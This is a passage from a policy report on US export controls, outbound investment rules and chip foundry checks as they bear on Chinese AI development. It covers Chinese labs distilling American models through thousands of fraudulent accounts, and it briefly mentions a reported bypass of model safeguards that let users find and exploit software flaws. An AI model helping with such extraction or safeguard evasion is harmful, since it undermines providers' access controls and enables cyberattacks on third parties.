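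The Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 changes that Morrison Foerster describes.

### Weights trained in a foreign data centre

No US export rule now deals specifically with carrying a finished model into China. Weights may still count as "technology" under the EAR, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to them probably releases technology. But technology without its own entry on the Commerce Control List generally needs a licence for China only if the recipient is a listed party or the end use is prohibited, such as military intelligence. Weights that a Chinese company trains in Malaysia are not of US origin, and the provision that would have brought them under US law depended on 4E091.

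In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described how this could work. Four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented Nvidia servers there, and they planned to bring the finished model back to China. The Indonesian servers that INF Tech rented and the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia fit the same pattern, in which the chips stay abroad and the Chinese company gets the model weights. No enforced US rule stopped an ordinary commercial company from taking the weights to China.

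Border checks would not do much to stop the export of model weights, which are easy to carry or send online. Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, has designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second in about seven hours.

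The remote access rule therefore restricts the computing but not the resulting model, so a Chinese developer that rents less than the threshold amount abroad may take home whatever it trains there. The rule could still strongly limit the training of large models. People familiar with Moonshot AI told The Business Times that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Such a delay would mean that its schedule has depended on foreign chips, although the company has an interest in making the rule look damaging.

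### Why using a hosted model has not been an export

When someone in Shanghai uses a model hosted on servers in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and the user gets back text. BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR in advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014, and a 2011 opinion supports that position. All three were still on the BIS website when the law firm Mayer Brown reviewed them in June 2026.

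Under a related rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule requires a "release", which BIS interpreted narrowly in 2016, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Seeing an item briefly or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. The user of a hosted model sees neither the weights nor the source code.

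One counter-argument is that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a patient user can recover much of a model's abilities from its answers. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Skilled programmers can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet BIS excludes finished programs from the deemed-export rule. Professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That could justify restricting some answers, but it is a poor basis for restricting a whole model.

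### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department treated access to AI models as an export. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied in every country and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

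Accounts differ on why the controls were imposed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another US company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that let users find and exploit unknown software flaws with the models. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports one unnamed person's claim that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. Both accounts could be true, but the second remains unproven.

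Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos requirement on June 26. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In the meantime Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued the government, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

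The legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule "without precedent". The other basis was a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It gives BIS more discretion but still concerns exports, so the government would have had to show that a model answering a question is an export. Entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time, would not have solved the problem because it covered copies of the weights, not use of the model.

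Other laws only partly cover access to hosted models. Treasury sanctions already extend to some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over remote access to items under the EAR, though the government might still have to show that a hosted model is such an item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry for models with defined technical features, so that every developer would know which models cause concern.

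The order also showed how hard it is to control access by nationality. A server exporter can check the buyer and the delivery address, but a hosted model may have millions of users whose citizenship the provider has never asked about. A narrower order that gave Anthropic time to verify its customers would probably have let Americans keep using the models.

### Company rules on Chinese customers

AI companies set their own limits on who may use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, including China. The bar applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites national security as the reason the company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

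This private rule resembles the government's chip controls. Like the headquarters test, it covers customers with a Chinese parent wherever they are located. Its ownership threshold is nearly the same as that of the suspended Affiliates Rule, so companies with ownership just below the threshold escape it too. But Anthropic can change its terms without a government rule-making and close an account the same day.

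But a company cannot demand bank records or search an office, and it sees only its own customers. Other providers may set looser terms, and some customers buy access through cloud platforms and resellers, so the developer depends on the seller's checks.

The Entity List does not close this gap, because a listing restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR, and BIS has long held that a hosted model's answers are not such items. BIS listed Zhipu, now Z.AI, in January 2025, yet US security agencies allege that by mid-2026 the company had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to gather material on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (July 2026) reported that the administration had considered listing more Chinese laboratories. Such listings would make it harder for the companies to buy American hardware and software, but would not by themselves require a licence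 for each question sent to Claude or GPT.

### What the laboratories reported about distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Competitors can use it to avoid much of the work of finding out how to make a model reason well or write good code. They can also have a stronger model write practice tasks or grade their own model's attempts.

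Three American developers reported such activity by foreign competitors in February 2026, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs despite its access restrictions. Anthropic, which gave the most detailed figures, said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

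| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, per Anthropic (February 2026) | Abilities it sought, per Anthropic | Allegation by US agencies (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically censored subjects | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images | Used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
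| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. That speed is hard to explain as ordinary customer use.

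Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It published only totals and a sample of the kind of question involved, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic has the best access to the evidence, but it also has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these laboratories and supports tighter export controls.

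The volume does not show whether the laboratories gained a lot or only a modest amount. If each DeepSeek exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. But examples of careful reasoning can improve a model far more per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training.

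Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says people wrongly take the fast progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress came from American models. It adds that a laboratory needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. This is plausible for training, but distillation also lets a laboratory with few chips get more out of them, which weakens the controls. The net effect depends on how much computing distillation saves, and the laboratories that know have not published it.

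### Government action since February 2026

Governments took longer to act. On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of using Anthropic's Fable model to build it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had set up an internal platform for large-scale distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft.

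The accusation is consistent with the dates, but Moonshot would have had little time. Fable was new when Anthropic switched it off on June 12, and the Commerce Department lifted its order on June 30, 16 days before Kimi K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable only for a few days in June and in the last two weeks before release. A laboratory that can redirect its traffic within a day could gather a lot of data in that time, but probably too late to change more than the final stages of training.

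In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

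Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It dates DeepSeek's collection of data for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, among the sources. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of the mismatch. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so querying that model does not evade any access restriction. These possible errors do not undermine the main allegation, which agrees with the companies' own reports, but they are a reason not to treat every detail as established.

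The advisory creates no legal duties. The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with each other and with cloud platforms. Under the second recommendation, an honest customer whom a company wrongly suspects would receive worse answers without knowing it.

Particle News, a news summary site, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced bills directing the administration to consider adding to the Entity List groups that distil American models in this way. Opening accounts under false names breaks a contract and can also be fraud. It is less clear whether training on a model's answers is theft when the customer has paid for them.

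China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The technique is common, since American laboratories distil their own models, but the charge is that Chinese companies used false accounts to distil other companies' models.

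By November 2026 the companies' defences seemed to have some effect. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but fell behind, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The remote access rule could delay the model into 2027. In the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size but, according to Z.AI, performs like models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI can still make progress with less help from American models, at least by refining a model it already has.

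### Whether to control weights again

The argument for weight controls is that a copy of a model's weights lets a developer skip the computing needed to train it. A Chinese developer using only the computing power it may rent abroad without triggering the remote access rule would need more than ten years to carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With a copy of the weights, it could avoid that work. It could also retrain the model to remove safeguards, and the American developer could not cut off its access as it can with a hosted model.

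Chip controls still limit what someone can do with a copy of a model's weights, because running the model takes chips and serving millions of users takes a great many. But a few hundred chips would be enough for a military or intelligence agency to search for software flaws or analyse documents. Chip controls offer the least protection against these uses, which US officials say they fear most.

Open models weaken the case for controlling American model weights. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China's lag behind the United States as having shrunk from up to five years to a few months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. Anyone can download them, so a control on American weights protects only that lead. The exemptions in 4E091 would already free every closed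 American model weaker than the best open one. The control would cover only a small group of recent models from a few companies, along with any stronger ones they have not released.

A few months can still matter, because a government that obtained a model capable of finding security flaws would gain most before others had repaired them. The June order followed reports about what two new models could do in cyberattacks. The small number of models also makes enforcement more practical. BIS cannot watch every file that crosses a border, but it could require a handful of companies to log who copies their strongest weights and where.

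Licences would do little to prevent theft, however, because thieves would not apply for them. Developers that earn their revenue from hosted access also already have a commercial reason not to give weights to foreign competitors. A licence requirement would therefore mainly affect activities that companies would have disclosed to the government anyway, such as running a model in a partner's data centre abroad.

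The effect of weight controls on research depends on their design. 4E091 did not cover published weights, so most academic work would have continued unchanged. It also exempted disclosures to some permanent foreign employees of American and allied companies. Visiting researchers, short-term contractors, university partners and companies outside the allied countries would have had more trouble getting unpublished weights.

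The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would also need revision. Training operations were a rough measure of ability in 2025, but a developer that distils from a stronger model can reach the same ability with far fewer. Its weights could then escape the control, while those of a less capable model that was trained inefficiently could be covered. A test of what a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws, would measure the danger more directly, but officials would have to run evaluations before they knew which models were covered.

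The security standards for storage were probably the more useful part of the 2025 rule. They applied even where a company needed no licence, and they addressed theft, the most likely way for a foreign government to obtain an unpublished model. The United States could bring them back without general licensing, as a condition for storing the few strongest models abroad.

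## Investment limits and companies that change their home country

An American venture fund that buys shares in a Shanghai AI start-up exports nothing under the EAR, although the start-up may spend the money on rented GPUs and engineers. The Treasury Department covers some of these deals through its Outbound Investment Security Program (31 CFR part 850), which took effect on January 2, 2025.

The Treasury's investment limits are aimed at investments that bring a Chinese company both money and "intangible benefits", such as help with management, hiring and finding customers. They leave out ordinary loans and listed shares because these rarely come with such help.

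### Who the rules cover

The rules bind "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. The law firm Foley Hoag notes that a foreign company's American subsidiary is a US person, but that this does not make the foreign parent one. A Chinese company's California subsidiary therefore faces the same limits as an American fund when it invests in China.

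Americans cannot avoid the rules by investing through a foreign company they control, because anyone who holds more than half of its votes must take all reasonable steps to stop it from making a banned investment. An American partner in a London fund also may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) counts a company as Chinese if its headquarters, principal place of business or place of incorporation is in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company also qualifies if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese citizens, companies and government bodies together own at least half of it. Shares held by Chinese citizens who are also US citizens or permanent residents do not count towards that half. A foreign holding company can also qualify if more than half of its revenue, profit or spending is attributable to Chinese companies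 in the restricted fields.

The rules apply to purchases of shares, convertible debt, joint ventures and new operations in China. They also cover stakes in foreign funds that the investor knows will probably back Chinese companies in these fields.

### Banned deals and notified deals

Part 850 covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It bans nearly all quantum deals, and in the other two fields it bans some deals and requires notice of others. For chip design, the Treasury borrowed BIS's thresholds. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that designs chips at or above the top level of entry 3A090, and must notify the Treasury if they invest in one that designs weaker chips.

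For AI, the rules depend on what a system is for and how much computing went into training it. They ban investment in a company that intends its system for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They also ban investment if training the system took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>24</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. If training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations but stayed within these limits, an American may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Investments involving smaller systems also require notification if the developer intends the system for purposes such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

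A strong model can be trained with well under the amount of computing that triggers a ban. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. If computing were the only test, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek after that run and would only have had to notify the Treasury.

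Outbound investors classify their own deals, and the Treasury does not review each one in advance. *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) contrasts this with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines individual foreign purchases of American companies. If outbound investors misclassify a deal, the Treasury considers what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and it can force them to sell a banned investment.

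The U.S. Treasury Department expected about 180 investors to file 318 notifications a year. According to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), it received about 100 in the first 21 months, or about 57 a year. Investors may have avoided deals that required a notification or failed to report them, or the forecast may have been too high. The Treasury suspects some failures to report, because it says it has been monitoring investment that was "either potentially prohibited or not notified".

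### Listed shares and small fund stakes

Americans may buy a company's publicly traded securities whatever the company does. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, for example, so an American can buy them without notifying anyone. When one shareholder sells to another, the company gains neither money nor advice. Newly issued shares do raise money for the company, so the case for exempting them is weaker. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) discusses further guidance that the Treasury published in December 2025.

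Another exception is for limited partners, who invest in a fund but do not manage it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a stake of up to $2 million is generally exempt, and a larger stake is exempt if the fund makes a binding promise not to use the investor's money for banned or notifiable deals. With such a promise, an American pension fund could put $50 million into a Hong Kong venture fund that also backs Chinese AI developers. But the promise may change little, because the venture fund can spend the pension fund's money on other companies and more of its other capital on the AI developers.

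The rules also exempt shares that employees receive as pay, some transactions within a corporate group, and buyouts in which an American acquires every Chinese-held stake and the company is no longer covered afterwards. According to National Law Review, investors may also honour binding commitments they made before January 2, 2025.

### What the COINS Act changes

Part 850 was based on an executive order by President Biden, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence law for fiscal 2026. Its provisions last for seven years.

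The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. It covers Venezuela only while the Maduro government remains in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The act also adds three fields of technology: high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound.

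The act also changes the definition of a covered company. It can cover companies "subject to direction or control" by Chinese companies or Communist Party members, even if those companies or members own less than half. JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* explains that the act also replaces the test based on revenue and spending with one that covers companies at least half-owned by a covered company.

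Latham & Watkins point out that investors will be able to ask the Treasury confidentially whether a proposed deal is banned. The Treasury had declined to offer this under part 850, partly because of the volume of deals. Congress has now authorised more staff and money. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) puts the funding at $150 million a year for two years, compared with a CFIUS budget of about $45 million in fiscal 2025.

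The act leaves the technical details to the Treasury, which proposed its rules on October 22, 2026, with comments due by December 7. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) gives March 13, 2027, as the legal deadline for a final version. Part 850 stays in force until then, and the new rules will not apply to earlier deals.

Under the Treasury's proposal, Americans could not invest in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, however small. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls this significantly more restrictive than the current rules. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots and autonomous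 vehicles. The proposal would also ban many biotechnology investments. Deals that would otherwise only have to be reported would be banned if they involve a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list).

The US Treasury's proposed rule would not cover stock purchases or investments of $50,000 or less (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

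### Where investment rules and export controls fail to meet

A company can count as Chinese under the Treasury's rules but not under BIS's. The Treasury considers the citizenship of individual shareholders, whereas only head offices and parent companies matter under BIS's headquarters test. The table shows how these tests apply to four hypothetical AI companies, none of them on the Entity List.

| Company | Headquarters test (BIS) | Part 850 (Treasury) | Proposed Treasury rules |
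|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in the Cayman Islands, run from Shanghai | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Run from Singapore, with no parent company; Chinese citizens own 60% | Probably not Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Run from Singapore; Chinese citizens own 40% and direct the management | Probably not Chinese | Not Chinese | Chinese |
| Head office in Singapore and Singaporean owners, but most of its business in Shanghai | Unclear | Depends on where its managers work | Chinese |

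The second company could buy advanced chips for a data centre in Japan without a licence, although an American fund might not be allowed to buy its shares. The proposed rules would widen this mismatch, because they extend the Treasury's definition and leave BIS's unchanged. Poor communication between the agencies probably doesn't explain the mismatch, since BIS says the Treasury helped to write the remote access rule. That rule came out less than four weeks after the investment proposal and kept the headquarters test.

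Part 850 also leaves a gap for investment in data centres abroad. Suppose an American fund pays for a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor that rents all its chips to a Beijing developer. Part 850 doesn't apply, because the fund's money goes to a Malaysian company. It would cover a joint venture with the developer that trained models, wherever the venture was located, but renting chips to the developer doesn't create a joint venture. The remote access rule covers the chips once the developer's share exceeds the threshold, but no rule covers the fund's investment. The fund could also finance a data centre in Texas for the same tenant, and neither agency's rules would apply.

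The limits are easier to avoid with loans than with shares, because Part 850 covers a loan only if it gives the lender something typical of ownership, such as a share of profits or a seat on the board. A bank could therefore lend a Shanghai AI developer $100 million at ordinary interest to rent GPUs, although an investor might not be allowed to buy $100 million of its shares. If the developer defaults and the lender takes shares it held as security, the lender has acquired equity and the rules can apply. Lenders take this seriously enough that their American trade body, the LSTA, offers model contract clauses in *Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

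People can also carry knowledge to a Chinese company without investing in it. An American researcher who moves from a California laboratory to one in Beijing makes no investment, and part 850 exempts shares received as pay. BIS controls the transfer of certain technology and restricts some work by Americans for Chinese chip factories, but it has no general rule against helping a Chinese company train a model. If the intangible benefits of American investment matter most, this is a large omission, because an experienced engineer may bring more of them than a venture fund.

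### Manus

The AI company Manus shows how investment rules in two countries can affect the same business. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched its AI agent, also called Manus, which can browse the web, write reports and carry out other tasks with little supervision.

The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in spring 2025, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). On May 9, 2025, the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury was examining Benchmark's ties to Manus. The inquiry did not mean that Benchmark had broken a rule, and the legal position was uncertain.

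While Manus's management worked in China, the company was Chinese under part 850 regardless of where its parent was incorporated. It is less clear whether it developed an AI system covered by the rules. A company that builds software around another developer's model counts as developing AI only if it designs or substantially modifies that model. If Manus used other companies' models largely unchanged, Benchmark could argue that it didn't have to notify the Treasury. If Manus had altered them substantially, whether the rules applied would have depended on the system's purpose and the computing power used to train it.

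That summer Manus moved to Singapore, closed most of its Chinese operations and laid off staff. China Money Network writes that the new incorporation let Butterfly Effect bypass the US investment limits, but under part 850 a Singapore company still counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens and companies own at least half of it. Manus had Chinese founders, and its shareholders included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund. The move would have avoided the limits only if all the Chinese holdings together came to less than half.

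Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the company moved. This explanation fits later investments better than Benchmark's, because the test in part 850 is what an investor knew when it bought the shares. The move may still have made the case politically harder to pursue, because the company appeared to be leaving China.

On December 29, 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Eight months after its launch, Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million. American rules were unlikely to stop the purchase, because a buyer that takes over every Chinese stake can use the buyout exception. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

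China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and on April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal (China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) gives national security as the reason for the order. Incorporation in Singapore gave Manus little protection, probably because Beijing had influence over its Chinese founders and shareholders.

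Meta had already connected its systems to Manus's, so it had to do more than return the shares. By June it had ended its operational links and data sharing with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the day of the sale. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (China Daily, 2026) calls the reversal rare for a prominent cross-border technology deal.

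Chinese investors then strengthened their position. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* that Tencent was negotiating for the biggest stake. In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million (S$639 million) from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Benchmark was not among the named participants. The company had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. It plans to hire in China again.

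US policy thus gave Manus a reason to become less Chinese, and China's intervention made that very costly. The Treasury's proposed rules would add to the pressure on similar companies by counting a company as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or if Chinese citizens directed its management. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury probably wants to prevent a repeat of the Manus case. Chinese founders who want American investors would then have to give up control as well as move. Beijing may try to stop them, so some Chinese start-ups will find it easier to raise money only at home.

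### Practice in the EU, Japan and South Korea

American investment limits are much less effective if other rich countries supply the same money. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU governments to review deals their investors had made outside the EU since 2021 in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The Commission was only gathering information and did not block any investment.

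Japan's foreign exchange law requires advance notice of outward investment in a few industries, such as weapons manufacturing, but does not single out AI. South Korea focuses on technology transfers. Its companies must notify the government or get its approval before they transfer designated "national core technologies" abroad, even within a joint venture. This covers some of the know-how that part 850 misses, but it does little to stop a Korean fund from buying shares in a Chinese AI company.

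Part 850 lets the Treasury exempt some deals involving countries that adopt their own measures, and the COINS Act directs the government to encourage other countries to do the same. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners harder, using the economic security clauses in recent trade deals.

### Arguments over wider limits

Supporters of wider limits argue that money can speed up military technology as surely as exports can, as Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press when the Treasury published its proposal. Rhodium Group adds that AI is advancing too fast for one computing threshold to identify advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 supports that point, and distillation makes the threshold even less reliable. A flat ban would need no threshold, so investors would no longer have to ask a start-up how much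 computing it had used.

Critics say that foreign investors would replace American ones. During the drafting of part 850, the US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024), a trade group, supported the aim of protecting national security but warned of "undue impediments" to global business. Venture investors told the Treasury that they would lose deals while they checked who owned a company. Some critics also feared that promising companies with Chinese links would move further from the United States. The Treasury replied that few deals would be affected and that it was working with allies to keep foreign money from replacing American investment.

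Manus's October funding round supports the critics' argument about money, since the company raised more than six times Benchmark's $75 million after an American buyer had to leave. But Manus is fashionable, and less popular start-ups may find Chinese funding much harder to get. The Treasury's case depends mainly on the value of American advice and contacts, which the round doesn't measure. Neither side has published good evidence of how much these contribute to a Chinese AI company.

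A flat ban would also leave the government with less information. The Treasury learned who was investing in Chinese chips and AI from the roughly 100 notifications it received, and the proposal would make some of those deals illegal. Law-abiding investors would stop making them, and other investors would have no reason to report them. The Treasury could still get some of this information by requiring investors to report the loans, fund stakes and data-centre investments that its rules now leave out, without banning them.

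## Foundries, memory chips and chipmaking equipment

A company that cannot buy or rent enough advanced chips can design its own and, like most chip designers, pay a foundry to make them. A foundry is a contract manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC, that prints many copies of a design on a silicon wafer. Each copy is called a die. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies, often with memory beside them, in a finished chip.

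The limits in entry 3A090 describe the finished chip, but a foundry may deliver only dies. The foundry can measure a die and estimate how many transistors (tiny switches) it contains, but it relies on the customer to say how fast the finished chip will run and who will use it. Before 2025, a restricted company could therefore order through a firm that foundries were free to serve. Huawei, a Chinese technology company under a strict US export ban since 2020, appears to have done this on a very large scale.

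### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made its main computing die. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC said it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 and had promptly reported a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's.

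The order came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining hardware. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei. The article adds that the chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made before the ban. TSMC therefore had an earlier Huawei design to compare with the order, which could matter in a legal case because the EAR define knowledge broadly.

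Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching the Sophgo design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die, and dated the trade to 2023 and 2024. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies, so three million would make at most 1.5 million processors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* gives a lower figure of around a million, which would be reasonable if some dies were faulty or went into the single-die 910B.

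A year after the first discovery, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with older memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). These teardowns are strong evidence of who made the parts, but the claim that Sophgo passed the dies to Huawei is based on the design match and on the account of American officials and legislators, which no court has tested.

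The consequences have been uneven. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. Huawei was already on the Entity List, so it had little more to lose from a listing, and it kept the dies. TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 (South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*). A fine that large is possible because BIS can charge up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction.

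BIS usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported no official action at the time, and in August 2026 the House committee still described the penalty as potential. TSMC might pay far less than the maximum. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million over $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei. TSMC has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

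### The presumption that a chip is restricted

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the top class of entry 3A090 and is meant for data centres. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, this applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. Because the presumption also covers phone and car chips, the rule gives manufacturers three ways to rebut it, which JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes.

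| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What that company confirms | Open since November 19, 2026, to designers from D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five added countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted designer | A designer that BIS has approved or treats as authorised | The chip is below the performance threshold | Yes |
| Foundry check | A foundry that packages the chip outside Macau and D:5 | The transistor count of the finished chip | No |
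| Packager check | A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The transistor count of the finished chip | No |

A chip's transistor count does not depend on what the customer says. The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, with separate limits for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

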